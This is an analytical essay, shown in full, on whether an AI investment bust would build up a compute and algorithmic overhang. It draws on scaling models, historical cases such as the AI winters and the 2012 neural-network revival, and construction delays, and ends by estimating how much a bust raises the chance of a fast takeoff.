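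They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family differ in size but share the same methods, so differences between them should reflect training compute alone. The theory predicts that plotting time horizon against compute on log scales gives a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long.

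This result supports their assumption about training, but it doesn't test the equation for algorithmic progress, which is what matters in a bust. Some evidence also weighs against a strict link. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The time horizon also hasn't grown at a constant rate. According to METR's updated figures, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. Experimental compute may have grown enough to explain this, but labs publish too little to check.

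In this model, even a slowdown much milder than a bust delays AI capabilities by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

### How much would algorithms improve in three years?

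The steady-state rule can't be applied directly to a bust. It would imply that algorithms stop improving as soon as experimental compute stops growing, when in fact they would slow down over several years. The original equation handles this case. If E is constant, A^β rises in a straight line, and

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start of the bust. Tadepalli integrates the same equation in a more general form. For threefold yearly growth, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. With β = 1 as an illustration, three years bring a gain of 1 + 3 × 1.10 = 4.3 times. Algorithms improve 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

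If E falls to a quarter, the algorithmic gain also depends on λ. Suppose experimental compute grew fourfold a year during the boom while algorithms improved threefold. The steady-state rule then gives λ/β = ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79. With β = 1, cutting E to a quarter reduces the initial growth rate to a third, and algorithms improve 2.1-fold over three years. If chips keep improving at the boom's rate, they multiply the gains by 3.3, so the jump after a full halt in frontier training is 14-fold if E stays constant and 7-fold if it falls to a quarter.

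Nobody knows the right value of β. Steady growth during a boom reveals only the ratio λ/β, so very different values of β fit the past equally well and disagree about a bust:

| β | Algorithmic gain, E constant | Jump after full halt | Algorithmic gain, E cut to a quarter | Jump after full halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 times | 89 times | 27 times | 89 times |
| 0.25 | 11 times | 37 times | 7 times | 23 times |
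| 0.5 | 7 times | 23 times | 3.8 times | 13 times |
| 1 | 4.3 times | 14 times | 2.1 times | 7 times |
| 1.26 | 3.7 times | 12 times | 1.8 times | 6 times |

The original 89-fold jump is one extreme, where ideas never get harder to find. The bottom row is the other, because a β above 1.26 would require λ to exceed 1. Doubling compute would then more than double the speed of research, which models of this kind usually rule out.

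Faster algorithmic progress during the boom would raise all these figures. If Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right, the same limit on λ means that three years of constant E would improve algorithms at least 15-fold, for a jump of about 50-fold. That is far below the 3,300-fold jump that would occur if tenfold annual progress continued through the bust. Slower chip progress would make the jumps smaller. If chips improved only 1.3-fold, the low estimate for a complete stop in spending, the jumps for β = 1 would fall from 14-fold and 7-fold to about 6-fold and 3-fold.

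A lab could keep E constant by running the same chips throughout the bust, which would be a fairly good outcome for research. If it could afford to keep its research budget constant in dollars instead, cheaper chips would raise E by 49% a year, and with β = 1 algorithms would improve 6.5-fold. But research would be hard to protect from a deep cut. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Cancelling all of those runs would therefore have saved a tenth of that compute, and any larger cut would have had to come out of experiments.

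After a partial cut, slower algorithmic progress would make AI seem to stall for much longer, but it wouldn't shrink the later jump. If training budgets and experimental compute both fell to a quarter, restoring the training budgets after three years would still bring a fourfold jump. But with β = 1, the frontier would take about 25 months to regain its old level instead of 11. After three years, before the jump, it would be only 1.7 times that level instead of 22 times.

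### Do the best methods work only at large scale?

In the equation, an improvement in algorithms helps large and small models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is probably wrong. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

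First they ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold suggested by multiplying their separate savings, because the improvements overlapped. They estimated from published work that other inventions added less than another factor of 10. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

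They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, while most later refinements to it saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

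Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers (a factor of 352) and a better balance between model size and training data (a factor of 3.7). Both gains were larger for larger models. Better data or untested methods might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

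These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which most of the gain is supposed to appear. The conclusion that the two changes dominate holds even if the difference between the slopes is off by 25%, but the exact totals might not.

If the finding is right, much of the "algorithmic progress" of the boom was a benefit of larger training runs. Labs got more out of the Transformer each year because they used it at greater scale, without having to invent anything. That source of progress would stop when the runs stopped growing. It also wouldn't reappear in full at the restart, because the last model before the bust would already be a Transformer trained at large scale. New methods should therefore be compared with that model's methods rather than with an LSTM.

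Researchers with few chips might also discard methods that work well only in large models, because those methods may look mediocre in small ones. The opposite mistake is common too. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A bust would therefore leave a stock of methods untested at large scale, including some useless ones and some much better than they seemed.

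The better algorithmic discoveries are the strongest case for an algorithmic overhang. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Researchers could make a discovery like that in the middle of a bust, and most of its value would appear only when someone could afford to train a huge model. Such discoveries are rare, so an average gain of fourfold could be misleading. A three-year bust might produce almost nothing, or it might produce a discovery as important as the Transformer.

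Even then, the restart would need enough compute to exploit the discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help here only as far as training compute rises to match them. Set A and T to 1 before the bust, and suppose that algorithms then improve 27-fold while chips allow 3.3 times as much training compute for the old budget. The new model is 3.3 × 3.3 = 11 times as capable, not 89 times, and most of the algorithmic gain is still unused. The real relationship is presumably less strict than this, but it shows how researchers could build up a large algorithmic overhang that a restart at the old budget couldn't fully release.

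### How much research could survive on small budgets?

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter took negligible compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Universities and small companies could afford such work in any plausible bust.

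But his estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and anything that labs kept secret. The number of operations used to develop the more demanding innovations has also been growing 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Research that needs little compute would still be possible, but it would account for a shrinking share of the innovations used at the frontier.

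Scarcity would also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods favour large models partly because everyone expected models to keep growing. Researchers who expected to stay short of compute would have more reason to improve small models. So would companies under financial pressure, since a model that costs less to run improves their profits immediately. This would keep algorithmic progress going and make AI better during the bust, but it would add less to the jump afterwards, because a method designed for small models might not help a huge one.

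Losing researchers could matter more than losing chips. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version of their equation in which people and compute both contribute, and cite an estimate that people account for about two-thirds of the combined input at OpenAI. With β = 1 and λ = 0.95, a lab that lost three-quarters of its experimental compute but kept all its researchers would work at about 65% of its old speed, and algorithms would improve 3.1-fold over three years. If it also lost three-quarters of its researchers, it would work at 27% of its old speed, and algorithms would improve 1.9-fold over the same period.

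Those numbers rest on the assumption that people can partly replace missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well they can, and its two models give opposite answers. In the main model, people and compute are good substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. If the second model is right, keeping the whole research team together wouldn't help much.

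Secrecy makes the loss of a lab worse. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technology causes differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach a given capability, while shared methods improved efficiency by 7.5-fold. A buyer can take over a bankrupt lab's data centres, but much of the lab's knowledge about training models is held by its staff and in code that only they understand. Those staff might take their knowledge to other labs, or they might leave AI altogether.

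A bust would also cut spending on data. Leading labs now spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Some data work is cheap, such as filtering text that a lab already has, but filtering a fixed collection can bring only limited gains. Patel and Han point out that most of the public datasets they studied are selections from the same collection of web pages.

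### Could AI systems do the research instead?

People have done the research so far, and Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute. That exclusion looks increasingly important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These systems would still exist after a bust, and if customers left and chips stood idle, running thousands of AI systems as researchers would become cheaper just as labs were laying people off.

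Tadepalli asks whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In his model, the research must pass two tests. The compute needed to run AI has to fall fast enough to supply ever more research labour, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the research. A score above 1 passes, and his best estimates are 1.07 for the first test and 3.45 for the second. Both are very uncertain. When he varied all his assumptions, research passed both tests in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading the 49% figure as a probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which a bust would make scarce.

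Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that AI progress can already sustain itself. They calculate that it would if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Scores have risen 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive over that period, or 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is an overestimate, but they expect the true figure to be rising.

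Running more copies of the same AI may not help for long. In an experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents running on idle chips could therefore find many easy improvements early in a bust but fail to keep up that pace for three years, unless the agents themselves got better.

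AI running on idle chips could still make up for many lost researchers. If AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output to about six times what people could produce alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another. If half the people then left, output would still be about three times what the full team could produce without AI. That is an upper limit, and labs already get some of this benefit, so the gain from idle chips would be smaller. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce it further.

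If AI research did become self-sustaining during a bust, AI could advance suddenly and become transformative on chips that companies had already installed, before investment recovered.

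## How abruptly could AI development restart?

After a bust, AI development would probably take about a year to restart and much longer to return to its old trend, if it ever did. Labs would first have to raise money, buy chips and rebuild their teams. The restart would be most abrupt if it began with a new algorithm that worked well on chips companies already owned.

### Would progress return to its old trend?

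Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of progress after a pause. Progress could return to its old trend (the catch-up model) or continue from where it stopped at its old rate (the resume-at-old-rate model).

To judge which is closer to the truth, he asks how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If capability depends on compute alone, the model would have matched GPT-4, and a lab that suddenly had the money could catch up at once. If most of the compute in a run far larger than any before it is wasted, the lab couldn't catch up at once even with the money.

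Labs also learn from each increase in scale. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Progress also helps produce further progress in other ways. AI tools speed up research, better models attract money and staff, and conversations with users provide training data. A lab that stops improving its models loses some of each, which makes full catch-up even less likely.

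Gan gives an exact version of the middle ground. His model covers an 18-month period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Compute quadruples every year and research speed grows with its square root, so a lab that waits a year resumes at twice its old speed. If the lab pauses for δ months at the start, an advance that was due in month t arrives in month t′, where

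2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(δ/12) − 1

For a pause of 12 months, this gives:

| When the advance was due | Delay if compute grows during the pause | Delay if compute stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 12 months | 12 months |
| Month 6 | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 7.0 months | 12 months |
| Month 18 | 5.2 months | 12 months |

The last column shows the resume-at-old-rate model, which is closer to a bust, when companies install few new machines. Even when compute keeps growing, the lab resumes from where it stopped and progresses faster, rather than jumping in capability on the day the pause ends. But Gan's lab does no research on stronger models while it waits, so it has no better algorithms ready to use. A lab that kept up small-scale research could start with a jump in capability.

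*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same model to a country six months behind the leader. If the leader had just halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries paused for two years and the follower then broke the agreement, it would still need 5.7 months, even though its compute would have grown 16-fold. Extra chips don't speed up copying the leader's methods, which is where much of the follower's progress comes from.

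### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for overhangs in other technologies. He used 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and output over time, and examined several hundred graphs. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the rapid growth had to come from better inputs, such as better chips in the case of AI. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

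The land speed record came closest, jumping when jet-powered cars arrived in 1963. The Second World War had started the long pause before that, and private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. But the rapid rise lasted only two years, didn't quite reach the old trend, and was followed by another pause. Heninger suspects that if the record had mattered more, someone would have tried a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother.

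Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better, but their progress paused for technical reasons. Most new generations of higher-capacity cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once. Progress stalled until engineers had all three, then quickly caught up with the old trend and continued along it. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and found another. Heninger set both cases aside because he wanted to know what would happen if a government stopped AI development, not if technical difficulties slowed it.

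Bans provided no clear example of an overhang. Heninger couldn't find comparable alcohol prices from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs to a tenth of their current level. Heninger points out that if they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the falling costs of the 1960s to the present and expect a millionfold cut.

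He concluded that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one than catch up. He still thinks an overhang is plausible enough to worry about.

Some readers of his article disagreed. One pointed to American aircraft carriers, which the navy built slowly between the wars, under a treaty limiting warships, while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's count, the navy had seven full-size carriers when the war began and added 27, and its total carrier strength grew more than eightfold in four years if each smaller carrier counts as 30% of a full-size one. Heninger found possible signs of an overhang in the American and Italian navies but not in those of other great powers, and decided the data were too poor to rely on. A navy's size also depends mostly on how much its government spends. Another commenter argued that the United States would have built many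 ships in any war with Japan.

Another reader thought nuclear power did have an overhang, because engineers had designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone had built. This reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then to speed up. AI might follow the same course after a long bust.

How well Heninger's cases apply to a bust depends on what causes the bust. If lenders stop financing data centres because interest rates rise, the cause is external, like the war that interrupted the land speed record. If investors leave because AI has stopped improving, the cause is internal, and fibre optics is the better comparison. Heninger excluded fibre optics because its interruption had an internal cause, though it is the clearest example of catching up. But fibre optics caught up because engineers solved a technical problem, and a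 bust would leave fewer people to solve the technical problems in AI.

Heninger's explanations for why overhangs are rare also apply only partly to a bust. He argues that governments seldom repeal bans completely, which is irrelevant to a bust because it involves no ban. He also argues that money and talent leave once excitement fades, and that suppliers invest less after losing a major customer. Both would probably matter more in a bust than in a legal pause. Heninger doesn't say how many of his graphs contained a pause with an outside cause, so few of them may be real tests.

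### What happened after the AI winters?

AI has had two long slumps. The first, from about 1974 to 1980, followed a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities. The second, from about 1987 to 1993, came after expert systems (programs that apply rules written by people) proved hard to extend beyond narrow tasks. Both slumps happened partly because AI itself had fallen short of what researchers promised.

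Computers kept getting cheaper throughout, so an overhang had plenty of time to build up. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes how AI researchers went from using $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Spending on each machine fell as fast as computing power per dollar rose, so a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second (MIPS) in both 1960 and 1990.

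A project with a 1960s budget could have bought about a thousand times as much computing power in 1990 as a typical project used. AI programs gained power over several years rather than all at once, as researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines and ordinary computers improved. Programs had 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and *AI's Sudden Boil* gives a figure of 1,000 for 2000. Even so, the results seemed sudden to Moravec, who wrote that machines were now reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

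For landmark AI systems, however, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found a similar rate and concluded that the winters had only a small effect on training compute. But Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from those 58 years, and Moravec was describing ordinary researchers rather than the best-equipped ones. Both accounts could be right if a few projects kept up with the hardware while most did not. If so, a few rich developers could prevent an overhang at the frontier even during a long winter.

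In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it depended on the typical computer, he argued, firing most AI researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed up progress. He also doubted that hardware was the main obstacle in many fields, because the people working in them thought the problem was that their programs lacked knowledge.

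Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that the cheaper alternatives were hard to use. When he tried to run a robot program on a machine with 4,096 processors, slow communication between the processors limited the machine to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk. He accepted that if a few researchers received an enormous amount of computing power overnight, other obstacles would then limit progress. This supports Stein-Perlman's doubts about full catch-up, since even free hardware wouldn't have produced a proportional jump in progress.

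### Did neural networks take off suddenly in 2012?

The revival of neural networks is a better test of whether AI can quickly make use of accumulated hardware, because graphics processors were already powerful before most AI researchers used them. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers had described the value of graphics processors for machine learning by 2005 and trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. People often date the revival to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that easily beat older methods in a 2012 competition and took less than a week to train on two gaming graphics cards.

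Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to grow faster, with no jump around 2012. Their doubling times imply that it rose about 1.5-fold a year before 2010 and about 4.3-fold a year afterwards.

According to OpenAI, the growth took years because it was hard to train on many chips at once. Until 2014 few researchers had the software to do so, so most used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100, but each extra chip helped less than the one before. Better ways of dividing the work, faster connections between chips and specialised hardware then made it practical to use more. By 2018 the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars, thousands of times the price of AlexNet's two cards. Technology companies could have afforded that in 2012, but nobody yet knew how to use so many chips well. These delays fit Epoch AI's tentative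 suggestion that developers spent most of the 2010s using up an overhang, until runs above about 10²² operations required large dedicated clusters.

Training compute appears to have jumped for a few systems in late 2015, when companies began to use 100 to 1,000 times as much as the existing trend, starting with AlphaGo, which learned to play Go. Sevilla and colleagues think large corporate budgets made this possible, though they aren't sure that these systems form a separate trend. Other systems continued to grow at their old rate. A rich developer can therefore leap well ahead of the field in compute, although the first system it trains this way may not transform the economy.

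Unlike the researchers of 2012, labs after a bust would already know how to train a model on tens of thousands of chips, so they wouldn't need to spend years reinventing the methods.

### What would hold up a restart?

Labs would first need to raise money. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would probably fund a tenfold expansion, see whether it made money, and then decide about the next, because funding a thousandfold expansion all at once would cost them too much if they were wrong. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors who had just been through a crash might want even smaller steps.

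Once a lab has money, it has to wait for equipment and buildings. Epoch AI estimated how long this takes at different levels of spending:

| What the lab needs | Spending on compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
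| New equipment in an existing chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, though Epoch AI thinks four months is also plausible. Money and urgency can shorten this. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Other delays are harder to shorten. Chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can do much of this work in parallel, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of these times.

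A lab that only wanted to restore its old budget would face few of these delays. Most of the boom's buildings and power connections would still exist, so the lab could buy new chips within about half a year, or rent old ones almost immediately. If chips had improved at the boom's pace during a three-year halt, the same money would buy 3.3 times the compute of the lab's last big run, which is less than the fivefold increase labs achieved every year of the boom. But if chipmakers had shut down production lines, new chips could take two years to arrive.

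Returning to the old trend would be much harder. After a three-year halt, a lab would have to spend 38 times its old budget, which would add about a year and a half to the wait under Epoch AI's rule. The trend would have moved further ahead by then. But the rule applies best to a lab's total compute, so a lab could make one run larger without waiting by taking chips from other work.

Researchers might return more slowly than investment. Heninger thinks investors could come back quickly after a ban, while researchers who had changed careers would be harder to win back and students would have chosen other subjects. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* doubted this, arguing that a pause would put people off the field only if it lasted at least five years and was expected to continue. For a bust of two or three years, the commenter is probably right about the field as a whole.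 But only a few labs have teams that can manage the largest training runs, and layoffs could break up those teams within weeks.

The last obstacle is getting a huge training run to work. After a three-year halt, labs would have many new methods that nobody had combined at full scale, and some would fail. The new methods are a bigger risk than the number of chips, because labs would be used to running that many. A careful lab would probably train a few medium-sized models first to find out which methods to keep.

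### How long would it take to use up an overhang?

RobertM argues that using up an overhang takes a minimum amount of time, however much money labs have. Many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a lab can't train on chips that a factory hasn't made, and it can't learn from a large training run until the run has finished.

RobertM then compares this minimum with the slow takeoff that would have happened without a pause. He thinks that takeoff might last a couple of years, giving researchers time to study increasingly powerful systems. They would lose much of that time only if labs used up the overhang far faster, within months or perhaps a year, and he doubts labs could move that fast.

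One commenter objected that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, so chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before and most of the overhang would still form. That objection is weaker for a bust, which cuts funding for every kind of AI work.

The earlier estimates of the jump give a rough idea of how abrupt the restart would be. Suppose the first big model appears a year after funding returns, with half a year to get chips and half a year to train and test the model. An 89-fold jump in effective compute equals 20 months of progress at the boom's pace, so the world would have 12 months to adjust to what would otherwise have taken 20. If experimental compute stayed flat during the bust and algorithms improved more slowly, the jump would be only about 14-fold. That equals roughly a year of progress at the boom's pace, so the restart would be no faster than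 the boom.

But a year's wait is useful only if people can study something during it. If a lab spent the year installing chips and then trained one enormous model, nobody would have had a chance to learn from a slightly weaker one. Medium-sized test models would help if labs released them or at least let safety researchers use them. Labs racing to be first after a bust might skip these models or keep the test results secret.

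### What could start the recovery?

AI development would probably restart most slowly if investors returned gradually. They would pay for one expansion, wait for customers to respond, and then consider another. Going by Epoch AI's waiting times, each round could take a year or more once labs needed new data centres. The public would also see each generation of models before the next one arrived. Competition could speed this up, because investors who had not backed the first successful lab might rush to fund its rivals.

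A government could move faster than companies, since it doesn't need to earn a profit at each step. Epoch AI suggests that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten construction times by spending huge sums upfront. A government could also speed up permits, or order companies to switch chips from serving customers to training. AlphaGo's large increase in compute gives some idea of how much a single determined spender can scale up.

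Even urgent state programmes take time. American shipyards needed years to build the wartime carriers, even though demand for them was almost unlimited. Money also can't make up for methods that don't work. The US Department of Defense spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and the second AI winter happened anyway.

A new algorithm could cause the most abrupt restart, because labs could use it without building anything first. Suppose researchers found a method that trained a given model with a hundredth of the usual compute. Any lab with working chips could try it within days and might have a much better model within months. The lab could rent stranded chips cheaply or divert some of the chips serving its customers. A good demonstration would also bring investors back, so the financial recovery would follow the first big advance rather than fund it.

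Other technologies have spread quickly when everything they needed was already in place. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name. Many people already owned computers and modems, which they used for email and older online services. After a bust, data centres, trained engineers and hundreds of millions of people used to AI would similarly be in place for a better AI system.

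The 2012 revival of neural networks is a reason for caution about predicting an abrupt restart. Graphics processors and neural networks were both available for years before most researchers combined them, and training runs then took several more years to grow to thousands of chips. The delay in scaling up is unlikely to recur, but researchers might again be slow to recognize an important method, because one that greatly improves large models can look ordinary in small ones. A bust would also leave fewer researchers to find such a method, although AI systems running on idle chips could do some of the searching.

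A lab that found a better algorithm could start training on the machines it already had, and the first public sign might be the finished model. Investors' funding rounds and government programmes give more warning because they lead to chip orders, power contracts and construction sites, which anyone can see months or years before a large model is ready.

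## How much does a possible bust weaken the case for a slow takeoff?

A possible bust weakens the case for a slow takeoff only slightly. If a fast takeoff has a 20% chance without a bust and a 40% chance with one, a 15% chance of a bust before transformative AI arrives raises the overall chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 23%. Raising it to 50% would take, for example, about a 50% chance of a bust and an 80% chance of a fast takeoff after one. A bust could also slow takeoff by leaving fewer chips for a powerful new AI to run on.

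### Which arguments from the boom would survive?

A bust could reverse the slack argument, because labs would no longer be spending nearly all they can. If it cut training budgets to a quarter of their previous level, labs could make their runs four times as large as soon as the money returned. High spending before the bust would then become a reason to expect a jump, since it would widen the gap that a restart could close.

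A bust would also give AI chip production more room to expand in existing factories. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen point out that a developer with enough money can take over factory capacity that now makes other chips, such as phone processors. When they wrote, AI used about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so AI chip production could grow nearly sevenfold before TSMC needed new factories. If the boom raised AI's share to 60%, production could grow less than twofold. A bust that cut the share back to 15% would make a nearly sevenfold increase possible again, provided that phone makers and other customers kept the factories busy in the meantime.

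The impact argument would mostly hold, because a crash can't undo revenue that AI has already earned. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $130 billion a year in revenue without a fast takeoff, which by Christiano's method multiplies the odds of a slow one by 3.2. A bust would stop that multiplier from rising, since revenue would pass no new milestones for a while.

A long fall in revenue would weaken the impact argument more than a fall in investment would, because revenue reflects what customers think AI is worth and not just what investors hope it will be worth. If AI's revenue fell to $30 billion a year and stayed there for five years, people who share Christiano's view would have to explain why customers had left. They would have much less to explain if only investors left.

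### How much does the overall probability change?

Let b be the chance of a bust before transformative AI, f the chance of a fast takeoff if there is no bust, and F the chance of a fast takeoff if there is one. The overall chance is

P(fast) = (1 − b) × f + b × F

With the illustrative values b = 0.15, f = 0.2 and F = 0.4, this gives 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.23. The same formula can also take the form

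P(fast) = f + b × (F − f)

so the possibility of a bust adds b × (F − f), which is 3 percentage points here. The addition is small because it multiplies two fractions. The table keeps f at 0.2 and varies the other two:

| Chance of a bust (b) | F = 0.1 | F = 0.4 | F = 0.6 | F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| 0.15 | 18.5% | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 26% | 32% | 38% |
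| 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Only the bottom right corner reaches 50%. Other combinations could also reach 50%, but they are no more plausible. For example, b would have to be 0.375 even if a fast takeoff were certain after a bust. If b is 0.15, the total would be only 32% under the same assumption.

The change also looks small next to the evidence from revenue, which multiplied the odds of a slow takeoff by 3.2 in Christiano's calculation. Going from 20% to 23% divides those odds by about 1.2, taking them from 4 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

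### What would justify high or low values?

Published forecasts of takeoff speed give a rough guide to f, though none gives separate figures for a world with a bust. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's own probabilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a different range of capabilities, from an "automated coder", which can do all of an AI project's coding, to superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

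| Forecast | Stretch of progress | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | From AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson | The same, but only for AI research tasks | 10% | 30% |
| AI Futures Project, model | Automated coder to superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
| AI Futures Project, one forecaster's own view | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

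If a fast takeoff is one that lasts under a year, f is between 0.1 and 0.3 in these forecasts, so 0.2 is a reasonable middle value. If three years still counts as fast, f could be 0.5 or more, and a bust would matter even less because a fast takeoff would already be likely.

The later transformative AI arrives, the higher b should be. The value of b also depends on what counts as a bust. Counting every 20% fall in spending would raise b but lower F, because most of those falls would leave almost no overhang.

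A high F requires a nearly complete halt in frontier training, or a new algorithm that works on chips companies already own. F is also higher if AI needs only a little more effective compute to go from doing some of the world's work to doing all of it. A partial cut followed by a gradual recovery would keep F close to f. Suppose that one bust in ten halts frontier training and the other nine only cut budgets, and that a fast takeoff follows 60% of the halts and 25% of the cuts. F is then about 0.29, and with b = 0.15 the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 21%. For F to reach 0.4, more than four busts in ten would have to be near-complete halts, so the value in the main example already favors the overhang scenario.

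### What would a bust reveal about AI?

F could be higher than f even if busts had no effect on takeoff, because a bust would be evidence about AI. It might mean that current methods can't produce transformative AI, which would then have to come from a different method that might arrive suddenly. Or it might mean only that AI companies couldn't turn the value they created into profit.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post, says generative AI could transform the economy while its developers lose money. Models that anyone can download are at most about a year behind the best ones, so a competitor can rent chips and offer nearly the same service cheaply, which limits what the leading labs can charge. But the post concludes that if there is a bubble, language models aren't a path to AGI, because a quick path to AGI would have justified the investment. This conclusion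 doesn't follow if the companies can't capture the value, or if their loans fall due before the value arrives.

A fall in share prices would be even less informative. Todd (2024) notes in *AI stocks could crash* that Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. He thought a crash could start if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year, even while AI's capabilities kept advancing.

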